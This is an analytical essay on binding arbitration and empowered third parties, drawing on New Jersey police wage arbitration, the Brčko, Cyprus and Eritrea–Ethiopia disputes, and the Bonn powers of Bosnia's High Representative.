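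The unions won between two thirds and three quarters of the final-offer cases because they asked for little more than the arbitrators already thought fair, though their win rate looked like bias. In 1980 the average union offer was a raise of 8.5 per cent and the average employer offer 5.7 per cent, so the midpoint was about 7.1. Conventional awards that year averaged 8.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If arbitrators in final-offer cases had the same spread of views, roughly 30 per cent would have favoured a raise below the midpoint and therefore picked the employer's offer. Employers actually won 27 per cent of the cases. The unions may have made more moderate offers because they were more afraid of losing.

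The predictions also worked for 1979 but failed for 1978, when the chance of an employer victory moved the wrong way as union offers rose. Ashenfelter and Bloom blamed confusion in the law's first year, when cities argued that a cap on municipal spending also limited police pay. In a separate test, Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, had practising arbitrators decide 25 invented cases. They found that the awards the arbitrators seemed to consider proper did not differ substantially between conventional and final-offer arbitration.

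The appointment procedure may make arbitrators similar. Klement and Neeman's arbitrators managed their records to keep getting work. Mas explains Ashenfelter's idea that, given the same motive, if arbitrators need both sides' approval, those who keep getting cases will be hard to tell apart. This fits de Clippel and colleagues' finding that the two sides in New Jersey struck the same names about as often as they would have by chance.

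In New Jersey, letting each side veto candidates seems to have reduced conflict over the appointment, the opposite of what the simple argument about vetoes predicts. But an agency drew up the list of seven names and the law guaranteed that one of them would get the job, whereas a state with a veto can leave the post empty. The arbitrators also expected more cases, while a person whom governments appoint once, to settle one treaty, has no such career to protect.

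Police pay is also easier to standardise than most things governments argue about. Ashenfelter and Bloom heard arbitrators described as "looking up and down the street", meaning that they copied what neighbouring towns paid. Two arbitrators who look at the same towns will reach similar figures.

The New Jersey arbitrators were also not fully interchangeable. When Ashenfelter and Bloom allowed each of the busier arbitrators a personal standard of fairness, the estimated spread of their views fell from 2.3 to 1.1 percentage points for 1978 and from 4.9 to 2.9 for 1980, but barely changed for 1979. So in two of the three years, part of the uncertainty came from who would decide. The samples were small, with four to seven arbitrators each year.

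Arbitrators may seem alike partly because they apply the same crude rule. Bloom, in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, found that conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference between the two sides' final offers, with almost no further systematic attention to the facts of the case, though much of the variation in their awards remained unexplained. If they do follow this rule, each side has a reason to exaggerate its offer. That would help explain why *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) found much higher settlement rates where the law provided final-offer arbitration than where it provided conventional arbitration.

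Vetoes work less well when only one side knows the candidates. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* reports that brokerage firms in arbitration with their customers often keep private rankings of arbitrators or lists of those to strike. The average firm in its securities data had been through 81 cases, while a customer with a single complaint has nothing comparable. A small state might be in a similar position when choosing an arbitrator for a dispute with a large state that has a permanent staff of international lawyers.

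### How officers work after losing an award

An award can formally end a dispute while the losing side withholds effort. Mas tested this with 383 final-offer cases from 255 New Jersey cities, comparing the number of crimes that local police solved by arrest in the year before and the year after each award.

Cities where the union went on to win and cities where it went on to lose had similar records beforehand. Afterwards, police who had won solved about 6 more crimes a month per 100,000 residents than before, and police who had lost solved about 10 fewer. The gap was 12 per cent of the average, took around four months to appear and lasted for about a year. Arrests for assault, robbery and property crime changed, but those for murder and rape did not, which suggests that officers cut back where they had most discretion. People arrested after a loss were also less likely to go to prison and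 received shorter sentences, perhaps because officers cooperated less with prosecutors.

Reported crime rose by 5.5 per cent after union losses. This result is less certain, because the difference in crime between cities where the union lost and cities where it won could be due to chance.

Disappointment seems to have mattered as well as money. The further the award fell below the union's demand, the more performance declined. When the union won, the size of the employer's rejected offer made no difference. Final-offer arbitration makes such disappointment likely, because it allows no compromise.

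Mas compared cases that officers lost with cases they won. Every case ended in a decision, so we cannot tell from the data whether officers would have worked harder under the same pay if their own union had agreed to it. The data do show that a party can comply with every term of an award and still harm the winner. A government that loses a treaty arbitration could do something similar by passing the required law and then carrying out no inspections.

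### Disputes that states choose to submit

Research on interstate disputes seems at first to strongly favour binding decisions. Much of it uses the Issue Correlates of War project, a data set of states' competing claims to territory, waters and rivers, and their attempts to settle them. *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* (Gent and Shannon, 2010) found that arbitrators and courts were more likely to end such claims than bilateral talks or third parties who could only propose terms. *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) found that states were more likely to carry out settlements that an international institution had reached through a binding procedure.

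The success rates of arbitration and mediation are hard to compare because states submit to arbitration the disputes they can accept losing. Suppose there are 100 disputes, half of them minor and half vital to the states involved. Arbitration would end 90 per cent of the minor disputes but only 30 per cent of the vital ones, because governments that lose something vital often refuse to comply. Suppose mediation would have the same success rates. If states send 40 minor and 10 vital disputes to arbitration and the rest to a mediator, arbitration will end 39 of its 50 disputes and mediation 21 of its 50, even though the two methods are equally effective.

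| | Minor disputes | Vital disputes | Disputes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 40 | 10 | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Mediation | 10 | 40 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Selection bias makes arbitration appear nearly twice as effective, although the example assumes that the two methods work equally well. If all 100 disputes had gone to arbitration, it would have ended 60 per cent of them. For a deadlock over something vital, the relevant figure is 30 per cent.

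There is good reason to think states choose this way. Gent and Shannon argued in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* (2011) that governments value control over the outcome and are most reluctant to give it up on the issues that matter most to them.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing similar disputes. In the example, the two methods would do equally well if minor and vital disputes were compared separately. But data sets omit some of what governments know. Two border disputes may involve the same area and population, while in one of them both governments have privately decided they could accept losing. Those governments will go to arbitration and comply with the award, which will make arbitration look more effective than it is.

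The arbitrator may still have helped the parties by taking the blame for a concession. If opposition at home was blocking a deal, the award ended a real deadlock. An award would help less if a government objected to the concession itself.

Selection can also make arbitration look less effective than it is. Governments often try to negotiate first and may settle the easiest disputes themselves, leaving arbitrators with harder ones than average. Labour records have the same problem, because only failed negotiations go to arbitration. Bloom corrected for this in *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* and found that arbitrated salaries in New Jersey were not significantly different from negotiated ones. The larger distortion is that the interstate studies cover only disputes in which governments were willing to let someone else decide. The labour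 records avoid it because arbitration is compulsory, so a city cannot keep its most important disputes away from the arbitrator.

### Pressure without the power to decide

Studies of mediation in international crises suggest that forceful mediators secure agreements more easily than lasting peace. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley and colleagues, 2006) sorted mediators into roles much like Zartman and Touval's. Mediators who used rewards and threats had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement, while those who only helped the parties communicate did most to reduce tension in the longer run.

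Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, found a similar trade-off over time. Mediation made peace more likely in the short run, but mediated crises were more likely to recur later. An outsider's money or threats can make a deal attractive, but once the outsider loses interest, the parties are left with terms they might not have chosen on their own. Selection may also explain part of this, since mediators tend to get the difficult cases.

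None of these mediators could issue a binding decision, so the findings apply to empowered mediators only by analogy. An award has one advantage over a deal struck under pressure, which is that the legal obligation remains after the arbitrator leaves. But if the loser complies because of pressure from other states, an award can fail when that pressure eases, just as a mediated deal can. Some losers never comply. Ethiopia, for example, refused to carry out a border award it had promised to accept.

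The length of the commitment probably matters here as much as the power to decide. A New York police contract lasted less than three years on average, so a union that lost could accept the award and try again at the next negotiation, whereas a state that loses territory has no later negotiation in which to regain it.

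## Single disputes handed to one person: Brčko, Cyprus and the Eritrea–Ethiopia border

Between 1995 and 2004, the parties to three conflicts agreed to let outsiders settle a question they could not settle themselves. In Bosnia, an American lawyer decided who would govern the town of Brčko, and his decision is still in force. In Cyprus, the UN Secretary-General completed a peace plan, which Greek Cypriot voters then rejected. A commission drew the border between Eritrea and Ethiopia, and Ethiopia resisted the result for most of the next sixteen years. Governments usually arbitrate only disputes they can accept losing, but these parties had fought wars over these questions. The three cases are therefore a harder test of binding discretion than most interstate cases.

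### One arbitrator for Brčko

The Dayton peace agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, divided the country into two self-governing entities. Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats run the Federation, and Serbs run Republika Srpska, which has an eastern and a western half. Brčko sits in the narrow corridor that joins the two halves. William Farrand, who later supervised the town, compares them to saddlebags in ADST's *Brčko District*, a collection of American diplomats' recollections. The Federation wanted Brčko for its river port and its bridges to Croatia. It also claimed the town on behalf of the Bosniaks and Croats who had made up most of its population until Serb forces drove nearly all of them out in 1992.

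Mediators at Dayton spent 21 days looking for a deal on Brčko. According to the Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Award* (1997), each delegation indicated that it was ready to leave and resume the war over the town. In the last hours, the delegations agreed to binding arbitration instead. They did not define the disputed area or mark it on a map, which probably made it easier to agree, since neither side had to admit what it might lose.

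Each entity would appoint one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third to preside. If they could not agree within thirty days, the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, would choose. They did not agree, and on 15 July 1996 the ICJ President appointed Roberts Owen. Neither side objected to him at the time, so the failure to agree on a presiding arbitrator did the arbitration very little harm.

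The usual rules for such a tribunal require two of the three arbitrators to agree. The heads of both Dayton delegations confirmed in writing that the presiding arbitrator, Owen, could decide alone if there was no majority. Otherwise he would have needed the vote of one side's nominee. Neither nominee was likely to support a compromise, so he would have been pushed towards giving the whole town to one side.

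Republika Srpska nearly stayed out of the Brčko arbitration. Its arbitrator, Vitomir Popović, missed the opening conference in August 1996, although Owen had travelled to the Bosnian Serb headquarters in Pale the day before to urge the Serbs to take part. Its officials argued that Owen had no jurisdiction because no map showed the disputed line. In December the head of its government wrote that Owen was using the arbitration as a "smoke screen" for a decision already made, withdrew Popović, and declared that his government would treat any later award as invalid.

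A month later, Republika Srpska sent three lawyers and nine witnesses to the hearing in Rome, and Popović came too. They probably had a good reason to come back, since Owen could have gone ahead without them and heard only the Federation's case.

### Two postponements and a shared district

The Federation argued that nobody should keep what they had taken by ethnic cleansing. Owen agreed that conquest gave Republika Srpska no right to the town. But he held that the Serb forces had wronged the Bosnian state, whose sovereignty Dayton had already confirmed, rather than the Federation, which did not exist when they attacked. *The Brčko Award of 14 February 1997*, a legal commentary, treats this as a refusal to apply the rule against recognising unlawful territorial gains.

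Republika Srpska argued that it had never understood at Dayton that it might lose the town. It also claimed that the peace agreement guaranteed it 49 per cent of Bosnia and an unbroken territory. Owen replied that Dayton had left this stretch of the boundary open, which was why the dispute had gone to arbitration.

Owen then put off the main decision. The award of February 1997 left the town in Serb hands for the time being, under an international supervisor who could issue binding orders. Owen considered both entities and the joint Bosnian institutions too unstable for a final choice. He also feared that a transfer to the Federation would make thousands of Serb refugees homeless again. The United Nations (1997) instead attributed the delay to disagreement between the two party-appointed arbitrators. Neither arbitrator signed the award, but Owen could overrule them both, so their disagreement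 can't be the whole explanation.

In March 1998 Owen postponed the decision again, though both sides said they wanted it at once. In the Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Supplemental Award* (1998), he wrote that events up to the end of 1997 had favoured giving the town to the Federation, because the Serb authorities had spent the year obstructing the supervisor and the return of refugees. But in January Republika Srpska had gained a new prime minister, Milorad Dodik, who then opposed the Serb nationalists and promised to carry out the Dayton agreement. Owen wanted to see whether the change would last. He expected critics to call this politics rather than law, and answered that the parties had asked him to allocate political control.

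Delaying the decision on Brcko caused harm. In the Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999), Owen noted that displaced Serbs were settling more firmly into other people's homes, that the owners were starting to give up hope of returning, and that donors and investors would not commit money until they knew who would govern.

Delaying the decision also gave him leverage that an arbitrator who rules only once does not have. He told Republika Srpska that its position in Brčko would weaken unless it could show "a very vigorous and consistent program of correction" during 1998. He warned the Federation that its claim would suffer if it kept Serbs from returning home to Sarajevo and elsewhere.

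Republika Srpska failed the test. About 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, most of them in homes that belonged to expelled Muslims and Croats, and only 142 families had applied to return to the Federation. Local Serb officials had been urging the displaced Serbs to stay. On 5 March 1999 Owen removed the town and the surrounding municipality from both entities' control. The district formally belongs to both entities, but its own elected multi-ethnic government runs it under the Bosnian state.

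Republika Srpska lost sole control but formally kept an unbroken territory, and its citizens could still travel freely between the two halves. The Federation got an open road north and the prospect of refugee returns. Owen wrote that he might well have given the Federation the Serb-held part of the municipality if Dodik had not appeared, but that it could not be trusted with sole control because it had done too little for displaced Serbs.

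Once more, neither side's arbitrator signed the decision. Hundreds of Bosnian Serbs demonstrated against it, but the protests eventually died down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Last Bosnian War Territorial Issue Settled*. The Office of the High Representative (OHR), which oversees the peace agreement, defended the result in its *Brcko Decision* as one without "winners or losers".

### What kept the Brčko award in force

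Owen could rely on more than the parties' promise to comply. The supervisor could issue orders that overrode local law and, from 1998, could dismiss officials who obstructed the peace agreement. American and other NATO troops had a base at the edge of the town. A political guarantee had been much less effective. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, had personally guaranteed at Dayton that Republika Srpska would comply, but Owen wrote in 1999 that Milošević had not done what was needed.

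The final award also allowed the tribunal to penalize an entity that seriously violated it by handing the district to the other entity. Suppose Republika Srpska values sole control of Brčko at 100, the shared district at 50 and Federation control at 0. It would gain 50 by seizing the district if there were no penalty, but with the penalty, seizing it is worse than sharing it if the chance of losing it to the Federation is above 50%. The tribunal has no troops of its own, so that chance depends on whether outside governments would enforce a transfer.

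For several years the district did better than the rest of Bosnia. The International Crisis Group's *Brčko Unsupervised* (2011) reports that refugees returned in large numbers, rival parties worked together, and the schools and police became multi-ethnic. By 2011, however, corruption in the district was severe. It had built a water plant that could purify 330 litres a second for a city network that could carry only 80, so the excess clean water went into the river.

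Crisis Group argued that the supervisor had failed to stem the corruption in more than a decade, and that keeping him gave local politicians an excuse to avoid responsibility. This resembles the complaint that labour negotiators come to depend on arbitrators. Crisis Group recommended ending supervision but keeping the tribunal as a safeguard. The supervisor suspended his work on 31 August 2012, according to OHR's *Brcko Supervision*, and the tribunal continued. When Owen died, the ICJ President again appointed the arbitrator, this time the American ambassador John Clint Williamson, as OHR's *ICJ President appoints John Clint Williamson as Brcko Arbitrator* announced.

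People still argue about whether the entities are complying with the award. Republika Srpska bought a derelict casino in the district, and critics called the purchase a violation. OHR's *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation* (2026) answered that only the tribunal could decide whether it was. Federalna's *Krug 99* (2026) reports that speakers at a forum in Sarajevo in June 2026 warned that violations could lead to the district's partition. One of them objected to residents holding the citizenship of an entity, though the annex to Owen's March 1999 award let residents choose one. These critics want the award enforced, which is a sign of how far people have come to accept it.

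Brčko is good evidence that binding discretion can end a deadlock, since mediators without it had tried for three weeks and failed. But troops, foreign aid and an official with sweeping powers backed Owen's decision, and few arbitrators in other negotiations could have as much support.

### Cyprus: a decision that voters could refuse

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. The Greek Cypriot government in the south has international recognition, while only Turkey recognises the Turkish Cypriot state in the north. By early 2004 Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had drafted a plan to reunite the island as a federation. Cyprus was due to join the European Union on 1 May that year, whether or not it reunited.

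The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004) gives Annan's account of what followed. In January, Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told him that Turkey did not mind his "filling in the blanks" if the parties could not agree on everything. On 10 February, the Greek Cypriot leader, Tassos Papadopoulos, and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktash, both refused the procedure Annan had suggested.

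The next day Denktash proposed giving Annan the power to resolve any deadlock that persisted in the talks, as well as to complete unfinished passages. Both sides wanted changes to the plan, and under the narrower power it might have gone to voters as it stood, which neither would accept. The wider discretion made agreement easier because each side could hope that Annan would use it in its favour. After two more days of bargaining, all the parties accepted the procedure on 13 February.

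The parties argued about Annan's mandate rather than whom to choose, because he was already UN Secretary-General and had written the plan. Papadopoulos had wanted parameters to guide Annan, and the last disagreements were over whether other organisations would take part and how to describe the roles of Greece and Turkey. The dispute did move from substance to procedure, but the argument over procedure lasted only three days.

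The parties gave Annan the final decision on the text, but it would take effect only if Greek and Turkish Cypriots both approved it in separate referendums. The Greek, Turkish and British parliaments would then also have to authorise their governments to sign a related treaty.

### How the parties bargained while they waited for Annan

Six weeks of talks produced little agreement between the leaders. The Greek Cypriots submitted their demands one paper at a time and did not hand over a full list, 44 pages long and without priorities, until 25 March. The Turkish Cypriots opened with demands that went well beyond the plan and did not reduce them until mid-March. When the talks moved to Bürgenstock, a Swiss resort, the two sides could not agree on who should attend a joint meeting, so UN officials carried proposals between them.

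This looks like the chilling effect, but the parties might have refused to compromise even without an arbitrator, since talks had also collapsed in March 2003, before Annan had the power to finish the text. In judging the negotiations, Annan also had a reason to blame the parties for what they disliked in the text, because their failure to agree had left him to write it.

The Cypriots worked together well on less contested matters. Nearly 300 of them sat on technical committees, which completed 131 laws and cooperation agreements and picked a flag from 1,506 entries.

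### What Annan decided, and the objections to it

Annan presented the final text shortly before midnight on 31 March. For the Greek Cypriots, he cut the period of transitional government from thirty months to two and roughly doubled the amount of property in the north that they could recover. He also replaced a permanent power to restrict property purchases in the north with one that would expire after 15 years.

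For the Turkish Cypriots, he slightly lowered the limits on how many Greek Cypriots could live in the north and let the northern state take steps to ensure that at least two thirds of its Cypriot permanent residents were native Turkish speakers. Voters would elect federal senators by mother tongue, so that Greek Cypriots who moved north could not take over the Turkish Cypriot seats. He also let 650 Turkish and 950 Greek soldiers stay on the island even after Turkey joined the European Union, in exchange for much lower troop numbers until then.

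Annan left the map and almost all of the provisions on the Treaty of Guarantee unchanged. Under this treaty, Greece, Turkey and Britain are guarantors of Cyprus. Greek Cypriots deny that it lets Turkey intervene by force on its own, and Turkey disagrees. Annan wrote that he had kept these provisions because the parties had not agreed to change them. He therefore did not use his discretion to break the deadlock on the question that frightened many Greek Cypriots most.

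Papadopoulos called for a "resounding No" in a broadcast on 7 April. He asked why Greek Cypriots should do away with their recognised state just as joining the European Union would strengthen it. He also complained that Annan had satisfied Turkey and largely ignored Greek Cypriot concerns. Annan rejected this, and wrote that he might have met more of those concerns if the Greek Cypriots had ranked them. AKEL, the largest Greek Cypriot party, wanted stronger guarantees on security and on Turkey's compliance with the settlement.

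Denktash opposed the plan as well. But he had stayed away from the Bürgenstock talks and given two colleagues full powers to negotiate for him, and one of them, Mehmet Ali Talat, campaigned for a Yes. Voters had just over three weeks to judge the plan. With its legal annexes, it came to 9,000 pages, according to UN News' *Annan submits final settlement plan for Cyprus referenda*. The Greek Cypriot Yes campaign was active only for the last ten days.

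On 24 April, 64.9 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters approved the plan and 75.8 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it, which made it void. Annan acknowledged that Greek Cypriots had much less reason to compromise by then than earlier, when Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leadership were holding back. Their entry to the European Union was secure, so they were comfortable without an agreement. He wrote that many of them saw little to gain from a settlement and a good deal of risk.

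Letting Annan finish the text may also have made it harder to win voters' approval. The leaders did not have to sign the final version, so Papadopoulos could campaign against a plan he had agreed to put to a vote. Doing so would have been much more awkward if he had negotiated and signed that version himself.

### Why later Cypriot talks excluded arbitration

After 2004, Greek Cypriot leaders made it a condition of new talks that nobody would arbitrate or impose a deadline. On 11 February 2014 the two sides' leaders, Nicos Anastasiades and Derviş Eroğlu, opened a new round with a joint declaration that ruled out "any kind of arbitration" and allowed a referendum only on a text the leaders had freely agreed.

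The declaration gave no reason for this, but it ruled out what the parties had done in 2004, and the Greek Cypriots' earlier demands make the connection hard to doubt. Anastasiades had supported Annan's plan, so distrust of the procedure had spread beyond the plan's opponents, or at least he could not ignore it. The distrust was only of letting the UN decide, since both sides still accepted it as a mediator.

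The UN did no better when it later mediated without Annan's power to decide. The talks collapsed at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in July 2017, and no full negotiation had replaced them by the end of 2025. The failure of Annan's plan is therefore poor evidence that a mediator without that power would have succeeded.

### Eritrea and Ethiopia: a binding border without enforcement

Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998 after fighting broke out around the border village of Badme, and tens of thousands of people died. In the Algiers Agreement of December 2000, the two governments gave the border to a commission whose decisions would be "final and binding". It had five members and decided by majority. Each government appointed two, and those four chose the British lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht as president. The UN Secretary-General would have chosen if they had failed to agree. The appointees of two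 governments that had only just stopped fighting were able to agree on a president, which counts against the claim that enemies will deadlock over who decides as they did over the dispute.

The commission had less freedom than Owen. The Algiers Agreement required it to apply the colonial treaties of 1900, 1902 and 1908 and the relevant international law, and barred it from deciding on general grounds of fairness. Each government seems to have expected to win on the law, so one was bound to be disappointed.

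The commission announced the border on 13 April 2002, and both governments claimed victory. Ethiopia told its public that it had won the village of Badme, but the line put Badme in Eritrea, as the commission confirmed the following year. In September 2003 Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, wrote to the UN that the decision was "totally illegal, unjust and irresponsible" and asked for another way to settle the contested parts.

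Ethiopia argued that it had long administered Badme and that the line cut through communities. The commission had found the evidence of Ethiopian administration too weak to override the treaty border. It also held that it could not move the line to avoid dividing a village unless both governments asked it to. Eritrea saw no reason to ask, because it had won and regarded Ethiopia's appeals for dialogue as an attempt to reopen a question that both had promised to treat as closed.

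In 2004 Ethiopia accepted the decision "in principle" but kept its troops in Badme. The commission could not put up boundary pillars without the two governments' cooperation, so in November 2007 it declared the border fixed by map coordinates and ended its work. The UN Security Council had demanded in 2005 that Ethiopia comply, but never imposed sanctions on it for refusing. UN peacekeepers patrolled a buffer zone but had no power to enforce the border, and they left in 2008 after Eritrea cut off their fuel.

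In June 2018, two months after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister, Ethiopia's ruling coalition announced that it would accept the decision in full. The two governments declared peace in July but did not go on to mark the border on the ground.

The commission's decision may have helped Abiy, who could accept existing terms instead of negotiating new ones. But a change of leadership ended Ethiopia's refusal, and for sixteen years the award may have made compromise harder. Eritrea had a final ruling in its favour and would not discuss adjustments, whereas a mediator might have arranged a trade of land or villages.

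### Ratification, enforcement and default appointment

| | Brčko | Cyprus | Eritrea–Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Who would govern the town | Terms of reunification | Where the border ran |
| Power | The presiding arbitrator could decide alone, on law and fairness | The UN Secretary-General could complete the text | Five commissioners decided by majority, on treaties and law |
| Choice of person | The ICJ President chose after the parties' arbitrators failed to agree | Already in office | The parties' commissioners agreed |
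| Decision | A district shared by both entities | A revised plan for a federation | A line that put Badme in Eritrea |
| Later approval | None | Two referendums, then three parliaments | None |
| Enforcement | A supervisor, troops and the threat of reallocation | None needed, as the plan was void | Peacekeepers who could not compel either side |
| Result | Still in force | Rejected | Ethiopia resisted until 2018 |

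Cyprus differs from the other two cases because voters had to ratify the result. If the entities' parliaments had needed to approve the Brčko award, both would probably have rejected it, since neither side's arbitrator would sign it. But the Cypriot leaders might never have let Annan finish the text if their voters had been unable to reject it. Requiring ratification makes parties more willing to hand over a decision because they can still reject it, but this also makes the decision worth less.

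Enforcement is the clearest difference between Brčko and Badme. In both places the losing side held the disputed territory and had promised to comply with the ruling. In Brčko, outsiders could dismiss the losing side's officials, and it risked losing more by resisting. Ethiopia could keep Badme with few consequences.

The default appointment made a visible difference only in Brčko, where the presiding post would have stayed empty without it. It may also have had a less visible effect on Eritrea and Ethiopia, because neither could have blocked the commission by refusing every candidate.

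Owen also had more room to compromise than Lauterpacht's commission. He could create a kind of government that neither side had asked for, while the commission had to put Badme on one side of the border. The limits on the commission may have reassured both governments when they signed, but they also meant that one government would lose the village the two had gone to war over.

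## Standing officials who can act alone: Bosnia's High Representative and the head of the WHO

Owen, Annan and the Eritrea–Ethiopia commission each had one dispute to settle. Since 1997, Bosnia's High Representative has claimed the power to settle almost any dispute that obstructs the peace agreement, including disputes nobody foresaw at Dayton. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, decides alone whether an outbreak is an international emergency. Governments elect the Director-General but try to choose the High Representative by consensus, and in early December 2026, nearly seven months after the last High Representative resigned, they still had not agreed on a successor.

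### How a coordinator came to impose laws

The High Representative began as a mediator. Bosnia, its two entities, Croatia and Yugoslavia asked for the post in OHR's *Annex 10*, the part of the Dayton agreement that created it. The High Representative was to "facilitate the Parties' own efforts", coordinate the civilian agencies, monitor the settlement, help resolve difficulties and report to outside governments, but had no authority over the NATO-led troops. The annex does not mention imposing laws or dismissing anyone, but Article V made the High Representative "the final authority in theater" on interpreting the annex.

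Bosnia's new constitution made deadlock likely. Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats each had one member of the Presidency and ways to block decisions they thought threatened their people. The first elections, in 1996, returned wartime leaders, some of whom wanted to secede. Two years after the war, the country still had no common passport, flag, currency or car number plates. The old plates showed which side a driver came from, so people were afraid to cross between the entities.

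In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), the group of governments and organisations that oversees the settlement, met in Bonn. OHR's *PIC Bonn Conclusions* lists other matters that the Bosnian leaders had failed to settle, including a foreign investment law, a customs tariff and trains between the entities. The council then welcomed the intention of the High Representative, the Spanish diplomat Carlos Westendorp, to make binding decisions on three subjects:

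- when and where the common institutions would meet, and who would chair them;
- interim measures when the parties could not agree, which would last until the Presidency or the Council of Ministers adopted a decision consistent with the peace agreement;
- other measures to carry out the agreement, including action against officials who broke it or missed meetings without good cause.

These became known as the Bonn powers. The third item is broad enough to cover most of what a government does.

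Westendorp argued that his right to interpret Annex 10 included the right to interpret the limits of his office. "Annex 10 even gives me the possibility to interpret my own authorities and powers," he said, as quoted in *Bosnia Reclaiming Local Power from International Authority*. *The 'Bonn Powers' of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina* (Banning, 2014) calls the legal basis of these powers a "figment". Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, likewise said in July 2026 that Annex 10 allows the High Representative only to mediate, News.ru reported.

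The UN Security Council endorsed Westendorp's reading of his powers in June 1998, and the Bosniak and Croat members of the Presidency had accepted the wider mandate, but the Serb member objected at once. Both delegations at Dayton had confirmed in writing that Owen could decide Brčko alone, whereas Bosnia's Serbs never clearly agreed to let the High Representative decide alone for the whole country.

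### Deadlines and decrees

The council gave the Bosnian leaders a last chance to settle some matters themselves. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that Westendorp would choose number plates if the leaders had not agreed on them by 31 January 1998. He could also decide on a flag. The day after the meeting, OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997) described the change as allowing "binding arbitration" and said member governments expected him to enforce the deadlines.

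The threat seemed to work immediately. The Independent reported that the three communities' leaders, after long resistance, agreed in Bonn on a passport design and a citizenship law. But they failed to get the citizenship law adopted at home by the 15 December deadline, and Westendorp imposed it on 16 December.

Westendorp imposed a flag in February 1998 and banknote designs in March. He also set up an interim authority to run the airport at Mostar, a city divided between Bosniaks and Croats. The new number plates used only letters that look the same in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and did not show where the owner lived. Those decisions ended deadlocks, and the flag and the currency are still in use. The flag was meant to be temporary, but Bosnia's politicians have never agreed on a replacement.

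Later High Representatives went much further, issuing 895 decisions between 1997 and 2009 that overrode or bypassed elected bodies. The table shows the total for each period and the figures for three of the eight categories.

| Period | All decisions | Removals and suspensions from office | Judicial reform | Suspects indicted for war crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 260 | 80 | 14 | 0 |
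| 2002–2005 | 498 | 68 | 135 | 104 |
| 2006–2009 | 137 | 35 | 33 | 7 |

The High Representative's decisions peaked at 158 in 2004, under Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader who held the post from 2002 until early 2006. After he left, the number fell to 12 in 2008. BiH Dayton Project's *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022), a paper that argues Republika Srpska's case, describes a long period without decrees after 2011. The Austrian diplomat Valentin Inzko ended that period in July 2021, days before leaving office, by outlawing genocide denial. Bosnian Serb politicians boycotted state institutions in response.

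Inzko's successor, the German politician Christian Schmidt, used the powers often. In 2023 a new Federation government could not take office because it lacked the vice-presidential approval the constitution required. Schmidt suspended the constitution, which allowed the government to take office, as Kliker.info's *Američki stav ključan za izbor novog visokog predstavnika* recounts.

### What the Bonn powers achieved

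The strongest evidence in favour of the powers is the institutions that High Representatives created when local politicians would not. In 2000 Wolfgang Petritsch imposed laws establishing a state border service and a state court, and Bosnia's parliament later adopted the court law. Other decrees helped refugees recover their homes. Bosnia's leaders might eventually have negotiated a border service, but in the two years before the Bonn meeting they could not even agree on number plates.

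Most politicians also obeyed, including many who lost their jobs. Thousands of foreign troops were in Bosnia, and the country depended on foreign aid. In March 1999 Westendorp dismissed Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska, who had tried to remove Prime Minister Milorad Dodik. Poplašen refused to go, but the dismissal took full effect that September.

The public was divided in the same way as the politicians. In a Gallup survey of June 2009, 60 per cent of Bosniaks and 59 per cent of Croats thought the office was still necessary, while 63 per cent of Serbs thought it was not. If one side sees the decider as its opponent's ally, the decider can still settle questions, but each decision may make that side less willing to accept the next.

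### Dependence and the lack of appeal

Critics say the High Representative's powers free politicians from having to compromise. Beglerović's *The Role, Expectations and Challenges of High Representative* (2022) cites Merdžanović's description of Bosnia's system as "imposed consociationalism". A consociational system shares power among groups through quotas and vetoes, and it depends on leaders fearing paralysis more than concessions. They have less reason to fear paralysis if an outsider will end it.

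Suppose a law is worth 10 to a party leader, but voting for the concessions in it would lose the leader support worth 4. Compromise is then worth 6, and deadlock is worth nothing. If the High Representative imposes the same law, the leader gets the full 10 without losing any support. Refusing to compromise is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a decree is above 60 per cent. This is the chilling effect again, except that here leaders on both sides may privately want the law they refuse to pass.

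The reasoning fails when one leader prefers no law at all. Republika Srpska's leaders opposed many state institutions because they wanted a weaker state. Without a High Representative, they would have had no reason to compromise on these institutions, and the result would have been deadlock or much weaker versions of them.

Decrees became rare after 2006, but agreements did not become easier, which is rough evidence that decrees were not the main thing preventing compromise. In June 2006 the council planned to close the office within a year, then gave up the plan eight months later because the country was too unstable. A joint American and European attempt to negotiate constitutional reform failed in 2009. By then the council had set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office, and the office's report to the Security Council in October 2026 recorded no progress on them, according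 to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. The decline in decrees is a weaker test than abolishing the powers would have been, because politicians could still expect somebody to use them again.

One of the five objectives is a law dividing state property, the land and buildings that Bosnia inherited from Yugoslavia, between the state and lower levels of government. Successive High Representatives have had the authority to impose such a law but have chosen not to settle the question permanently. That makes it hard to know whether the parties are deadlocked over property or waiting for a decree.

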